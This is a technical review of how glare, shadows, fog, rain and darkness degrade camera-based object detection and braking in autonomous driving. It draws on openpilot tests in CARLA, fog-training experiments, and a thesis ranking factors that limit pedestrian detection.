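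In the stopping test, the RAV4 had its largest safety margin in glare, with the sun low ahead, whether it stopped behind the sedan or the ambulance. *Data generation using simulation technology to improve perception mechanism of autonomous vehicles* predicts instead that lens flare and shadows will both hinder camera-based detection. In the following test, glare did make the car stray farther from the centre of its lane and from the 22-metre gap.

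### Can a replay predict real braking?

Testing hundreds of sun positions with the RAV4 would have taken too long, so the researchers used replays for the sweeps. Replays also make the conditions easier to compare, because the camera follows the same recorded path with the same timing in every run. When a bad estimate makes a real car brake late, the car is closer to the obstacle in every later image, which changes the images used for later estimates.

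To check that replays predict braking, Beck and colleagues compared the mean detection ratio in the replays with the RAV4's mean minimum TTC across the nine conditions. The correlation was −0.9 (p = 0.001). The more the model overestimated the distance in a replay, the closer the real car came to a collision under the same conditions. Within the RAV4's own 45 runs, the correlation was −0.89. In the following test, replays also predicted the gap (−0.87) and the distance from the lane's centre (0.93).

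This is good evidence that the distance estimate matters for braking, but nine averages are too few to show precisely how closely the two are related. Even if the averages were independent, a standard 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about −0.59 to −0.98.

They also come from only two vehicles, four from the sedan and five from the ambulance. If the sedan produces both higher ratios and smaller safety margins, the difference between vehicles could explain much of the correlation. Each sweep used a single vehicle, so it depends on how ratio and safety margin are related across conditions for that vehicle, which Beck and colleagues don't report separately.

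The choice of path is another limitation. All the replays used paths that the RAV4 had driven at night behind the sedan, and both sweeps used only the first of these. The researchers call the choice arbitrary, but these runs had the weakest braking. A replay in good light may therefore move the camera towards the obstacle faster than openpilot would have driven given those images. This could affect the estimates, because Supercombo works from a sequence of images and openpilot's final distance figure also depends on speed. Both sweeps also covered only one road, with the same curve and roadside objects in every run.

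The ratio also depends on the virtual camera. If the camera's focal length were 10% shorter than the model was designed for, every vehicle would look 10% smaller and the model would tend to place it farther away. The difference in the ratio between two sun positions on the same path is therefore more reliable than the ratio at either position.

Openpilot normally combines the camera with the RAV4's built-in radar, which doesn't need light. Beck and colleagues disabled the radar to test vision alone. With the radar on, some of the collisions might not have happened.

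### The sun sweep

The sun sweep consisted of 333 replays in clear weather with the black sedan. The sun's altitude ranged from 0° to 90° and its azimuth from 0° to 360°. If the runs were evenly spread, there was about one for every 10° by 10° patch of sky. That spacing is much finer than in Vassilev and colleagues' grid, but the sweep doesn't include night, when the RAV4 had its collisions.

The detection ratio fell considerably only when the sun was directly ahead. The estimates became much worse when the sun was behind the car and to the right.

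Beck and colleagues attribute the worse estimates to the shadows of pillars at the side of the road. With the sun at the right rear, shadows fall forwards and to the left, so those of pillars on the right can cross the lane in front of the camera. Their length is

shadow length = pillar height / tan(sun altitude).

A 5-metre pillar casts a shadow 28 metres long when the sun is 10° above the horizon, 9 metres at 30° and 3 metres at 60°. A small change in the sun's position can therefore move a shadow into or out of the lane.

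Beck and colleagues report the problem only when the sun is at the right rear, which supports this explanation. If sunlight on the back of the sedan had caused the errors, the sun at the left rear should have caused similar ones. But they didn't remove the pillars or turn off the shadows. Fremont and colleagues did turn off the shadows in their X-Plane test, so their evidence for a shadow failure is stronger. Beck and colleagues also didn't drive the RAV4 with the sun at the right rear, so the effect on real braking is a prediction.

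If the pillars are the cause, the dangerous azimuth is specific to this stretch of road, and a road without pillars wouldn't have one. Shadows might also explain why the RAV4 stopped more safely behind the sedan in heavy rain than on a clear evening, when shadows are long. This is a guess, because the researchers don't give the sun's azimuth for the evening runs.

### Did glare improve the estimate?

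A fall in the detection ratio from 1.3 to 1.0 would mean that glare made the distance estimate more accurate, while a fall from 1.0 to 0.8 would mean that glare made it less accurate, but in a direction that makes the car brake early. Beck and colleagues don't discuss which happened, and they say they can't explain why the model performs more safely in glare.

In the car-following test, the car kept its lane and its gap less well in glare than in other conditions. A better estimate of the scene should have let it do at least as well, so glare more likely caused an error in the safe direction.

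One possible cause is the shadow of the vehicle ahead. When the sun is 10° above the horizon in front of the camera, a car 1.4 metres tall casts a shadow about 8 metres long towards the camera. If the model detected the near edge of the shadow as the back of the car, it would place the car several metres too close. Nobody has tested this explanation in openpilot, but repeating the glare runs without shadows would test it.

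The stopping test can't distinguish an accurate model from an overly cautious one, because it only penalises getting too close. A model that always estimated half the true distance would do very well. On a real road, a car using that model would brake too early and leave overly large gaps, and the driver behind might not expect it to slow down. Repeating the glare runs on an empty road would show whether openpilot also brakes when there is nothing ahead.

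### The fog sweep

The fog sweep used the ambulance instead of the sedan, in the heaviest rain in mid-afternoon. Its 95 replays covered fog densities from 5 to 100. Fog had little effect below a density of about 40, but above that the detection ratio worsened roughly linearly. From the relation between the ratio and the RAV4's braking, Beck and colleagues estimate that the car would crash at densities above about 60.

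The RAV4 never drove in fog that thick. Its only foggy runs had a density of 15, where the sweep found almost no effect. The estimate therefore assumes that overestimating the distance in thick fog leads to the same braking as an equal overestimate at night. This is reasonable if the model still produces a steady distance estimate, since the controller receives the same number in both cases, but less so if the distance estimate fluctuates or the model stops detecting the ambulance. The formula for the detection ratio doesn't cover cases where the model reports no vehicle, which become more likely as the fog thickens.

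The threshold of 60 also depends on speed. Braking at 4 m/s², a car needs about 22 metres to stop from 13.4 metres per second (30 mph), but 112 metres from 30 metres per second, a typical motorway speed. Fog hides distant objects before near ones, so a density that causes no trouble at 30 mph could be dangerous on a motorway. The average over the whole approach could conceal a loss of detection at long range.

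The threshold of 60 is not a visibility distance. It might be lower for the black sedan, whose distance the model overestimated more consistently. It might also differ in dry fog, because every run included the heaviest rain.

### Openpilot since these tests

Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that the US road safety regulator opened an investigation on 21 September 2026 into five real-world crashes in which cars with comma.ai devices ran into stopped or slow vehicles in their lane. The regulator's early review suggests that openpilot may not have detected or responded to those vehicles adequately, but leaves open whether light or weather played a part.

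In one fatal crash, a 2022 RAV4 hit an empty police car that had its emergency lights on. According to Infobae's *Dispositivo de manejo asistido de Comma.ai, bajo investigación* (2026), the RAV4 was running a version of the software that a third party had modified. Infobae also notes comma.ai's warning that stationary vehicles in the lane can impair its cruise control.

These crashes can't confirm the results from CARLA, partly because the vision model has changed. Beck and colleagues give their version as 8.13, presumably 0.8.13, which came out before June 2022. The next release had a larger model that used two road-facing cameras. The release notes in *github commaai/openpilot v0.9.0* describe another new model, which relies less on previous frames. Comma.ai later changed the network's architecture.

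Version 0.10, from 2025, aimed to improve detection of stopped cars. According to comma.ai's release post, *openpilot 0.10*, training of the lead-vehicle output had ignored 78% of low-speed frames. Comma.ai changed the filter to reduce this to 52% and reports significantly better detection of stopped cars, especially at low approach speeds. It tested the change in 25 CARLA scenarios with a stopped car ahead. The post mentions varying the approach speed, but not the lighting or weather.

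The distance estimate has also lost some of its influence on braking. In the version Beck and colleagues tested, the estimate went directly to the controller that set the car's speed. Version 0.9.0 introduced an experimental mode in which the neural network also plans the car's speed, but *openpilot 0.9.0* says the separate policy for keeping distance from the vehicle ahead remained active. By the version described in *openpilot 0.11*, this mode used the network's estimates of the vehicle ahead only as a fallback.

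In version 0.10, the standard mode still used a separate policy for the vehicle ahead, so the detection ratio remained relevant in that mode. In the newer experimental mode, a car could brake correctly or too late whether its distance estimate was good or poor, so a new sun or fog sweep of that mode would need to record the acceleration the network outputs as well as its distance estimate.

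## Fog in steps, with and without fog in the training data

Openpilot's distance estimates in CARLA began to worsen at a fog density of about 40, but that sweep couldn't show why. Fog can cause a miss in two ways. It may remove the object from the image almost completely, so that no detector could find it. Or the object may still be visible, but the detector misses it because it was trained on too few foggy images to recognize a pale, low-contrast car. Foggy training images can help in the second case, but in the first, the vehicle has to slow down or rely on another sensor, such as radar.

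To help separate the effect of missing image information from that of training, researchers can train a second detector on foggy images and test both detectors in the same fog. If the second one does better, the foggy images contained information that the first one failed to use. Any remaining drop in performance is harder to interpret, because it could come from missing information or from imperfect training.

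### Pedestrians at five fog settings

*Fairness in Autonomous Driving* used CARLA to test DETR, a transformer-based object detector. DETR was trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and the researchers didn't retrain it. They set the fog to 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%. A car on autopilot drove through a simulated town and recorded an image every five seconds of simulated time, which gave about 1,000 images per experiment. The pedestrians came from ten of CARLA's person types, which differed in gender, body size and skin tone.

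The ground-truth boxes came from CARLA's segmentation camera, which labels each pixel with the kind of object visible there, so hidden pedestrians didn't count as misses.

The researchers measured recall at ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 and averaged the results into a mean average recall (mAR). They also measured precision, and they averaged confidence separately for correct and false boxes. Performance generally fell as the fog thickened. They plotted this decline as curves and gave exact figures for each fog level only for the differences between groups of pedestrians.

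| Fog setting | Largest mAR gap by body size | Largest mAR gap by gender |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.45 | 4.71 |
| 25% | 7.85 | 2.73 |
| 50% | 5.14 | 2.42 |
| 75% | 3.24 | 1.43 |
| 100% | 4.95 | 2.27 |

DETR detected children worst at every fog level, while gender and skin tone made little difference. The gaps can shrink even if fog reduces recall by the same proportion for children and adults. For example, if recall fell from 60% to 20% for adults and from 50% to 17% for children, both groups would lose about two thirds of their detections, but the gap would shrink from 10 points to 3. The small rise at 100% could be chance, because each body-size group contains only three person types.

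Confidence was lowest for distant pedestrians, and it fell further in thicker fog. The researchers sorted pedestrians into near, middle and far by the area of their bounding boxes, so a child could count as farther away than an adult at the same distance. Among the largest boxes, the difference between children and adults disappeared. This suggests that children are hard to detect mainly because they cover fewer pixels, and that as fog thickens, the detector misses small figures first, whether they are children or distant adults.

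The average confidence of correct boxes understates the decline because it leaves out pedestrians the detector misses. If DETR finds three people with confidences of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.55, the average is 0.80. If fog then hides the third person, the average rises to 0.93. False alarms can also have high confidence. In one example from *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, DETR found a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.99 at fog settings of 0, 50 and 100. At 100, it also reported a person with a confidence of 0.80 where there was nobody.

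The researchers ran cloud and rain at the same five levels but focused on fog in their results. They consider CARLA's clouds less useful for this kind of test because adding cloud darkens the sky but raises the ambient light.

They tested darkness on photographs from FACET, a set of 32,000 images with labels for people's perceived skin tone, rather than on CARLA images. They multiplied every pixel value by a factor between 0 and 1, and DETR did worse as the factor fell, for every skin tone. This doesn't simulate night, because it adds no headlights, street lamps or camera noise. A factor of 0.5 also removes very little information, since doubling the pixel values restores the picture apart from rounding. At 0.1, the usual 256 brightness levels shrink to about 26, so some detail is lost.

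The fog results can't separate lost information from unfamiliar images either, because the researchers had no version of DETR trained in fog.

### Swapping the training and test weather

In *Assessing the Impact of Fog on Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems*, da Silva and Camargo Junior trained the detector YOLOv8 on clear photographs, foggy ones or both, and tested it on each kind. They used real photographs from the driving dataset BDD100K instead of a simulator, 7,892 for training and 2,008 for testing, and made the foggy versions with Foggy-CycleGAN, a neural network that adds fog to clear pictures. "Clear" here means only that no fog was added, since the original photographs cover various kinds of weather and light.

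The table gives the average precision for each class, in per cent, at an IoU of 0.5. An epoch is one pass through the training images.

| Training → test | Cars, 10 epochs | Pedestrians, 10 epochs | Traffic lights, 10 epochs | Traffic signs, 10 epochs | Cars, 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear → clear | 77.5 | 55.4 | 53.5 | 62.7 | 81.0 |
| Clear → fog | 23.1 | 15.3 | 0.29 | 1.13 | 24.7 |
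| Fog → fog | 61.5 | 32.5 | 34.7 | 36.0 | 68.7 |
| Fog → clear | 38.9 | 27.1 | 0.66 | 2.84 | 38.2 |
| Both → clear | 75.9 | 51.4 | 49.9 | 57.9 | 80.0 |
| Both → fog | 56.7 | 30.6 | 29.5 | 32.6 | 66.9 |

After ten epochs of training, fog lowered the car score of the detector trained in clear weather from 77.5 to 23.1. Training in fog raised the fog score to 61.5, recovering 38.4 of the 54.4 points lost. By this measure, about 70% of the drop came from the detector's unfamiliarity with foggy images. For pedestrians, training in fog recovered only 17.2 of the 40.1 points lost, or 43%.

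Testing the fog-trained detector on clear photographs gives even stronger evidence that unfamiliarity matters. It scored only 38.9 on them, much lower than in fog, even though the clear photographs contain everything needed to find the cars and the foggy ones show less. Training on both kinds of image avoided most of the problem. The detector trained on both scored 1.6 points lower on clear images than the one trained only on clear images, and 4.8 points lower in fog than the one trained only on fog.

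Some of the 16.0 points that remain after ten epochs reflect too little training rather than information lost to fog. After 100 epochs, the total fall was 56.3 points and training in fog recovered 44.0, leaving 12.3. Longer training doesn't add information to the images, so the ten-epoch detector must have left some of the information in them unused. Training in fog can also go wrong by penalising the detector for missing cars that the fog hides completely, because those cars keep their true boxes.

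The recovered 38.4 points are uncertain too. A single program made all the fog, so a detector trained on its images may learn quirks that real fog lacks. The two detectors compared also learned from different images. Da Silva and Camargo Junior report one score per combination, with no repeated training runs to show how much the scores vary by chance.

The paper's text lists fog-to-clear, at 38.9%, as the worst result for cars, but its table shows a lower figure of 23.1% for clear-to-fog. The table is right, since the paper gives an overall mAP of 9.97% for clear-to-fog, and the four classes average almost exactly that if cars score 23.1%. If cars scored 38.9%, the average would be 13.9%.

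The same check confirms that the tiny values for traffic lights and signs are percentages, not the result of misplaced decimal points, but they are still suspicious. Da Silva and Camargo Junior suggest that the traffic-light values may indicate an inconsistency in the model or the data. Fog would explain why a clear-trained detector misses a distant light, but the fog-trained detector also finds almost none in clear photographs.

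One possible cause is a small shift between each photograph and its foggy version. If a traffic light is 10 pixels wide and the detector's box is 4 pixels too far to the side, the IoU is 0.43, which counts as a miss. For a car 100 pixels wide, the same shift gives an IoU of 0.92. A detector trained and tested on the same kind of image would learn the shift, which fits the much better scores when both the training and test images are foggy. Nobody has published a check of this, but laying a few foggy images over their originals would show whether the shift exists.

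### The same test with fog of known visibility

Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, ran the comparison on scenes from CARLA. They rendered each scene in clear air with a depth image, which gives the distance of every pixel, and calculated the fog from those distances instead of using CARLA's own fog setting. The foggy and clear images therefore show exactly the same scene, and each fog level has a known visibility, the distance at which an object keeps only 5% of its contrast. The detector was a medium-sized YOLOv8, tested on 7,188 images per fog level. The labels covered cars, vans and lorries up to 100 metres away, by day and at night.

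*Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (Chaar and Weidl, 2026) describes a similar test on real photographs from the self-driving car company Waymo. Chaar and Weidl estimated distances with a neural network, added four levels of fog, and trained one YOLOv12 detector for clear air and one for each fog level. They also counted objects up to 100 metres away. Under the 5% definition, their fog levels correspond to visibilities of about 100, 50, 33 and 25 metres.

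All scores in the table are mAP at an IoU of 0.5. When tested without fog, the detectors trained on clear images scored 0.692 in CARLA and 0.424 on the Waymo photographs.

| Images | Visibility | Trained in clear air | Trained in the same fog | Share of the fall recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 165 m | 0.561 | 0.693 | 101% |
| CARLA | 100 m | 0.459 | 0.716 | 110% |
| CARLA | 50 m | 0.272 | 0.647 | 89% |
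| Waymo | 100 m | 0.338 | 0.397 | 69% |
| Waymo | 50 m | 0.255 | 0.358 | 61% |
| Waymo | 33 m | 0.188 | 0.324 | 58% |
| Waymo | 25 m | 0.141 | 0.265 | 44% |

In light fog in CARLA, with a visibility of 165 metres, the clear-trained detector's performance fell only because its training data contained no fog. The fog-trained detector did as well in this fog as the clear-trained one did without fog. At this visibility, even a car 100 metres away keeps 16% of its contrast.

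The densest CARLA fog destroys information. Contrast falls by the same factor over every equal stretch of fog, so an object that keeps 5% of its contrast at 50 metres keeps 0.25% at 100. In an image with 256 brightness levels, the difference between black and white shrinks to about 13 levels at 50 metres, 3 at 75 metres and less than 1 at 100. Training can't help a detector find a car that has the same pixel values as the fog around it. However, such cars account for a small part of the misses, since training in this fog raised recall from 0.253 to 0.591, close to the 0.623 that the clear-trained detector achieved in clear air.

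The detector trained with fog scored higher at a visibility of 100 metres than the detector trained without fog scored in clear conditions. Panwar and colleagues think fog simplifies the task by washing out the background while the labelled vehicles stay visible. The difference is also small enough that it could come from variation between training runs. In either case, fog can't add information about a car, so the difference between two scores reflects how easily a detector learns as well as how much information the images contain.

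Removing haze from the images improved detection without retraining the detector, which is further evidence that the fog was unfamiliar to it. The Dark Channel Prior, a haze-removal formula from 2009 that needs no training, raised the clear-trained detector's score in the densest fog from 0.272 to 0.438. The formula uses only the foggy image, so the information behind this improvement must already have been in it.

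Fog training helped less on the Waymo photographs than on Panwar and colleagues' simulated scenes, even at the same visibility of 50 metres. Panwar and colleagues labelled only vehicles, and their scenes give exact distances for calculating the fog, but neither study tests whether these differences explain why the benefit differed.

Both experiments probably make fog too easy to learn, because adding fog to a finished image fades the camera noise along with the car. In real fog, the camera adds noise after the fog has faded the car, and that noise could easily hide a difference of three brightness levels.

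### Does the training fog have to match?

In the heaviest fog, where visibility was 25 metres, Chaar and Weidl's detector did better when trained on slightly lighter fog. It scored 0.295 after training at a visibility of 33 metres and 0.265 after training at 25 metres. Training on fog can therefore recover at least 54% of the score lost at 25 metres, rather than the 44% in the table. They suggest that extreme fog degrades the training images so much that the detector learns less from them. Similarly, *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) reports that a detector trained on visibilities from 50 to 300 metres did about as well at 150 metres as one trained only at 150 metres.

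In an earlier CARLA experiment, matching the training fog to the test fog did improve detection. *Improving the Perception of Objects Under Daylight Foggy Conditions* (Chaar, Raiyn and Weidl, 2024) trained separate detectors at fog settings of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%, and each did best at its own setting. In heavy fog, matched training raised recall from 43.4% to 63.6% and precision from 86.8% to 93.1%. Even so, recall fell as the fog thickened and as objects got farther away.

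A detector can also improve in CARLA's fog without training on it. In *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix*, Gurbindo, Brando and colleagues (2025) edited clear CARLA images with a generative model that follows written instructions, such as a request for dense fog. They removed edited images in which objects had disappeared or the weather looked unrealistic. The new training set was the same size as the original, with 40% of the images unedited and 20% each edited to show fog, rain and night. They then tested the detectors on 254 scenes that CARLA itself had rendered in all four conditions.

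| Test images from CARLA | Faster R-CNN, clear training | Faster R-CNN, edited training | YOLOv10 Medium, clear training | YOLOv10 Medium, edited training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.881 | 0.838 | 0.536 | 0.550 |
| Fog | 0.635 | 0.781 | 0.395 | 0.493 |
| Night | 0.556 | 0.717 | 0.336 | 0.457 |
| Rain | 0.680 | 0.688 | 0.380 | 0.435 |

Faster R-CNN, an older detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them, lost 0.246 in fog and regained 0.146, or 59% of the loss. Training on CARLA's own fog might have recovered more, since the training images contained only an imitation of it. At night, the edited images recovered about half of the loss.

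In rain, by contrast, training on images edited to show rain recovered almost none of the performance Faster R-CNN had lost, but about a third of what YOLOv10 had lost on the same test images. The rain may have hidden some objects completely, or the edited rain, which included drops on the lens, may not have looked enough like CARLA's. Faster R-CNN may also have already been using information that YOLOv10 had to learn to use. The share that training recovers therefore depends on the detector as well as the weather.

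Fog reduced pedestrian detection more than vehicle detection here as well. When Faster R-CNN was trained on clear images, its score fell from 0.780 to 0.469 for pedestrians and from 0.923 to 0.694 for vehicles. For traffic lights, it fell less, from 0.933 to 0.769. Fog therefore doesn't always push scores for small objects close to zero, which makes a fault in the generated images a more likely explanation for the near-zero traffic-light scores from da Silva and Camargo Junior.

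Gurbindo and colleagues repeated the experiment, training on real photographs and testing on 250 photographs of real fog. Training on edited photographs raised Faster R-CNN's score in fog only from 0.429 to 0.449, a gain that could be due to chance, and neither of the two YOLOv10 models clearly improved.

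## Lighting and weather compared with other causes of missed detections

Fog lowered detection scores in all of these experiments, but detectors also miss people who are far away, half hidden or dressed in the colour of the background. To judge how much light and weather matter, a tester has to measure those other causes on the same images. Smajić (2022) did this for 21 possible causes and six detectors in *Safety Analysis of Deep Learning based 2D Pedestrian Detectors*, a master's thesis from Goethe University Frankfurt written in cooperation with Volkswagen. The thesis finds that 16 of the 21 affect detection. Fog ranks sixth, and the sky, the time of day and wet roads rank last among the 16.

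The main image set is synthetic and comes from KI Absicherung, a German government-funded project on safe AI for automated driving. Smajić calls its renderer only the "KI-A simulation" and cites a project document with "modern game engine" in its title. Smajić trained the detectors on 56,161 of these images and tested them on another 145,518. Five of the detectors were then trained further on 2,700 real photographs from CityPersons, a set of daytime street scenes from German cities, and tested on 500 more. CityPersons has no weather labels, so every result on fog, sky, time of day and wetness comes from rendered images.

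Smajić sorted the finished images by one factor at a time and looked at how the score changed. This isn't a strict sweep, because the images differ in many ways at once.

| Detector | Method | F1, synthetic images | F1, real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | Two-stage, also outlines each person | 0.933 | 0.860 |
| Faster R-CNN | Two-stage | 0.930 | 0.860 |
| Keypoint R-CNN | Two-stage, also locates joints | 0.930 | not tested |
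| FCOS | One-stage | 0.921 | 0.851 |
| RetinaNet | One-stage | 0.893 | 0.831 |
| SSD300 | One-stage, much faster | 0.739 | 0.638 |

One-stage detectors find and classify objects in a single pass, without the separate region proposals used by two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN. Smajić expected the extra tasks of outlining people and finding their joints to make a detector more robust, but they made almost no difference.

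### What counts as a failure and as a cause

The scores use a safety metric that ignores some misses. At 50 km/h, the usual urban limit in Germany, a car needs about 40 metres to stop with normal braking and 27.5 metres with emergency braking, according to the testing company TÜV Rheinland. Smajić therefore counts a missed pedestrian only within 50 metres of the car. Missing a pedestrian who is largely hidden behind a nearer one doesn't count either, since the car would already have to brake for the nearer person. A predicted box needs an IoU of only 0.25 with the true box to count as a detection, because noticing a person matters more than placing the box exactly.

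Recall covers only the safety-relevant pedestrians, but precision counts every real person found as a correct detection. If a detector finds 8 of 10 relevant pedestrians and 5 distant ones, and reports one person who isn't there, its recall is 8/10, its precision is 13/14, and its F1 score is 0.86. Each detector ran at the confidence threshold that gave it the best F1 score on a separate set of images. These thresholds ranged from 0.25 for SSD300 to 0.85 for Keypoint R-CNN.

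A factor counts as a "performance limiting factor" if detection clearly drops at some of its values and a shortage of training images with those values can't explain the drop. The second condition addresses the problem of unfamiliar fog from the earlier experiments. Smajić checked both conditions by eye, using graphs that show each detector's score above a histogram of the training data.

### Where light and weather rank

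Smajić plots a separate curve for each detector but describes the size of each effect for all six together. The last column gives the conclusions from the conference paper on the same study, *Performance Limiting Factors of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues, 2022).

| Rank | Factor | Effect on the synthetic images | Severity in the thesis | Limiting factor in the paper? |
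|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Fog | F1 falls steadily, by over 50% in thick fog | High | Yes |
| 13 | Brightness of the pedestrian | Recall over 30% lower for very bright people | Low | No |
| 14 | Sky | F1 lowest under a clear sky, about 5% higher under partial cloud | Low | No |
| 15 | Hour | F1 about 10% lower with the sun near the horizon | Low | No |
| 16 | Wet road | F1 almost 10% lower | Low | Yes |
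| 17 | Lens flare | Too few images to judge | None | No |
| 21 | Brightness of the whole image | No clear effect | None | No |

The five factors ranked above fog describe how the pedestrian appears in the image. In order, they are entropy (how varied the pixels in the pedestrian's box are), occlusion, the sharpness of the pedestrian's outline, the proportions of the box and its height in pixels. Recall drops noticeably once about 40% of a person is hidden and collapses beyond 90%.

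Fog should probably rank higher. Smajić measured fog by F1 but the five factors above it by recall, and F1 falls more slowly than recall when precision stays steady. Faster R-CNN has a precision of 0.977 and a recall of 0.888. If missed pedestrians alone halved its F1 score, its recall would have to fall by roughly two thirds, to about 0.31. By comparison, outline sharpness, ranked third, lowers recall by about half.

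Distance ranks only ninth, but the metric excludes people more than 50 metres away. Bayzidi and colleagues set this limit partly because distance was already known to matter and would have made the other factors harder to study. The limit also hides part of fog's effect, because fog obscures distant people first.

Time of day ranks low, but the data does not include night. Its only three categories are day, a medium sun (the beginning of sunset or end of sunrise), and a low sun (the end of sunset or beginning of sunrise). A low sun reduces performance by about 10%, roughly half the gap between Faster R-CNN and SSD300. For a car that drives only by day, the choice between those two detectors would matter more than the time of day.

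Other conditions may also explain the smaller effects. One of the thesis's sample images shows moderate fog over a road with puddles. If wet roads often occur with fog in this data, some of the loss attributed to wetness is due to fog. Smajić suspects that the apparent effect of the sky also comes from other conditions, since pedestrians stand on the ground and the detectors had no obvious reason to do worst under a clear sky. A controlled sweep could settle both cases by wetting the road without adding fog and by changing the clouds without moving the sun.

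The detectors did worst under a clear sky, missed many very bright pedestrians, and, on the synthetic images, also did worse when a person's outline was extremely sharp. Strong, direct sunlight on people could explain all three results, but this is a guess. The detectors may instead have missed the very bright pedestrians because the training images contained few of them.

The two accounts of the study also differ on which factors pass the test. The thesis accepts 16 and the paper nine. The paper rejects entropy and box proportions, which rank first and fourth in the thesis, as well as the hour and the sky. Both rely on visual judgement of the graphs, and the thesis applies its test unevenly. It accepts box proportions although it attributes their effect at least partly to missing training data, but it rejects lens flare because there was too little data. Fog and wet roads are the only weather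 factors on both lists, and the case for fog is much stronger because its effect is so large.

Even a reliable ranking wouldn't give the share of misses that weather causes, because that share also depends on how often the weather occurs. Suppose a detector misses 70% of pedestrians in thick fog and 10% elsewhere. If 50 of 1,000 pedestrians are in thick fog, it misses 35 there and 95 elsewhere, so 27% of the misses happen in fog. If only 10 are in thick fog, the share is about 7%.

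### How dim light acts through contrast

Entropy and the sharpness of the outline depend partly on the light, so some of the failures ranked under those two factors are also lighting failures. Bayzidi and colleagues attribute weak outlines to low illumination or similar colours, as when someone in a black jacket stands in front of a dark building.

A dark coat might have a pixel value of 30 and the road behind it a value of 90, so the brightness changes by 60 at the edge of the coat. If dusk reduces all the light to a fifth and the camera doesn't compensate, the values become 6 and 18, and the change is only 12. The thesis measures sharpness by averaging such changes along the pedestrian's outline. Recall was about 50% lower for pedestrians with the weakest outlines. This is one of the best-supported findings in the thesis, because it held in both the synthetic images and the real photographs,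 even though many pedestrians in the training data had outlines this weak.

Dim light also limits entropy, which is

H = −Σ Pₖ log₂ Pₖ,

where Pₖ is the share of pixels with brightness level k. With 256 levels, H can reach 8 bits. An image darkened to a tenth has about 26 levels left, and H can't exceed 4.7 bits. Fog also lowers entropy when it turns a person and the background into similar shades of pale grey.

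The thesis nevertheless rejects a factor called "contrast to background". This result doesn't show that contrast in the ordinary sense is unimportant, because the formula compares how much pixel values vary within the pedestrian with how much they vary within the background. It takes the difference between the two standard deviations, so a plain black coat scores zero in front of either a plain white wall or a plain black one.

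A tester correcting for other causes of missed detections can hold distance and occlusion fixed, but changing contrast is one of the main ways that light and fog affect an image. A comparison of noon and dusk that included only pedestrians with equally sharp outlines would remove much of the effect it was meant to measure.

Smajić didn't check whether the pedestrians missed under a low sun were the ones with weak outlines. A small sweep could test this by showing the same person in a dark coat and a pale coat, at noon and at dusk. If dusk causes misses mainly by reducing the person's contrast with the road, the pale coat should prevent most of the extra misses at dusk. Low contrast may also explain Openpilot's trouble with the black sedan at night.

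### Detection distance

Low contrast can also make a detector find the same object later. With a focal length of f pixels, a person h metres tall who must fill at least p pixels for the detector to find them becomes detectable at

D = f × h / p.

With a focal length f = 400 pixels and a person of height h = 1.75 metres, a detector that needs the person to be at least 20 pixels tall can find them up to 35 metres away. If dim light raises that minimum to 40 pixels, the distance shrinks to 17.5 metres, even though the person's size hasn't changed.

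Guo's (2025) master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Speed control methods for autonomous vehicles*, uses detection distance to decide how fast a car may drive. Guo coupled CARLA with the traffic simulator SUMO and generated images in rain, in fog, at night and on wet ground. Each lighting condition combines a cloudiness setting with a sun altitude. Guo compares detection distances and false positive rates across weather conditions, detection models and confidence thresholds. A separate simulation gives the braking distance for different speeds, slopes and levels of road friction. The car is within its safe limits if its braking distance is shorter than the detection distance.

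An invented example shows what this adds to a pass-or-fail score. A car approaches a stopped vehicle from 100 metres away, and the detector passes if it finds the vehicle any time before the car reaches it. The car takes one second to react, then brakes at 4 m/s² on a dry road or 3 m/s² on a wet one.

| Condition | First detected at | Pass or fail | Highest speed from which the car can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
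| Clear noon, dry road | 80 m | Pass | 78 km/h |
| Dusk, dry road | 35 m | Pass | 48 km/h |
| Rain at dusk, wet road | 35 m | Pass | 42 km/h |

All three runs pass, but a car travelling at 50 km/h would stop in time only in the first. Guo simulates braking separately because rain lengthens the braking distance even if it doesn't affect the detector, as the last row shows.

A lower confidence threshold lengthens the detection distance but lets through more false alarms, so a long distance means little without the false positive rate. The average distance is also too optimistic as a safety limit. If detection distances follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 metres and a standard deviation of 10, the detector doesn't find about one object in six until it is within 40 metres, the normal stopping distance at 50 km/h.

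### Do different detectors have the same weaknesses?

Bayzidi and colleagues found similar trends across their six detectors, although when the edge of the image cut off part of a person, recall fell by about 10% for the two-stage detectors and 20% for the one-stage ones. All six use the same 50-layer network to extract features and were trained on the same synthetic images, so the similar trends are weak evidence of how detectors with other feature-extraction networks or different training would behave.

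Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, compared four pretrained detectors on 100 real photographs, 60 from dashboard cameras and 40 from COCO. They added each condition with image-editing software rather than rendering it, increasing its strength in steps of 2.5% until the detector's result no longer matched its result on the original photograph. The table gives the average strength at which the result first changed, as a percentage of the software's maximum.

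| Condition | Detectron2 | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv5s | YOLOv11s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 12.5 | 36.5 | 19.3 | 15.1 |
| Shadow | 10.4 | 51.2 | 20.2 | 19.5 |
| Brightening | 16.5 | 100 | 24.0 | 25.0 |
| Rain | 40.4 | 62.1 | 39.4 | 40.2 |
| Fog | 54.2 | 70.0 | 59.0 | 61.1 |
| Sun flare | 54.5 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 52.7 |
| Darkening | 88.5 | 98.8 | 88.6 | 90.5 |

Snow and shadow caused the earliest failures in all four detectors, and darkening caused the latest failures in three of them. Brightening never made Faster R-CNN fail, but it disrupted the other three detectors at a quarter of full strength or less.

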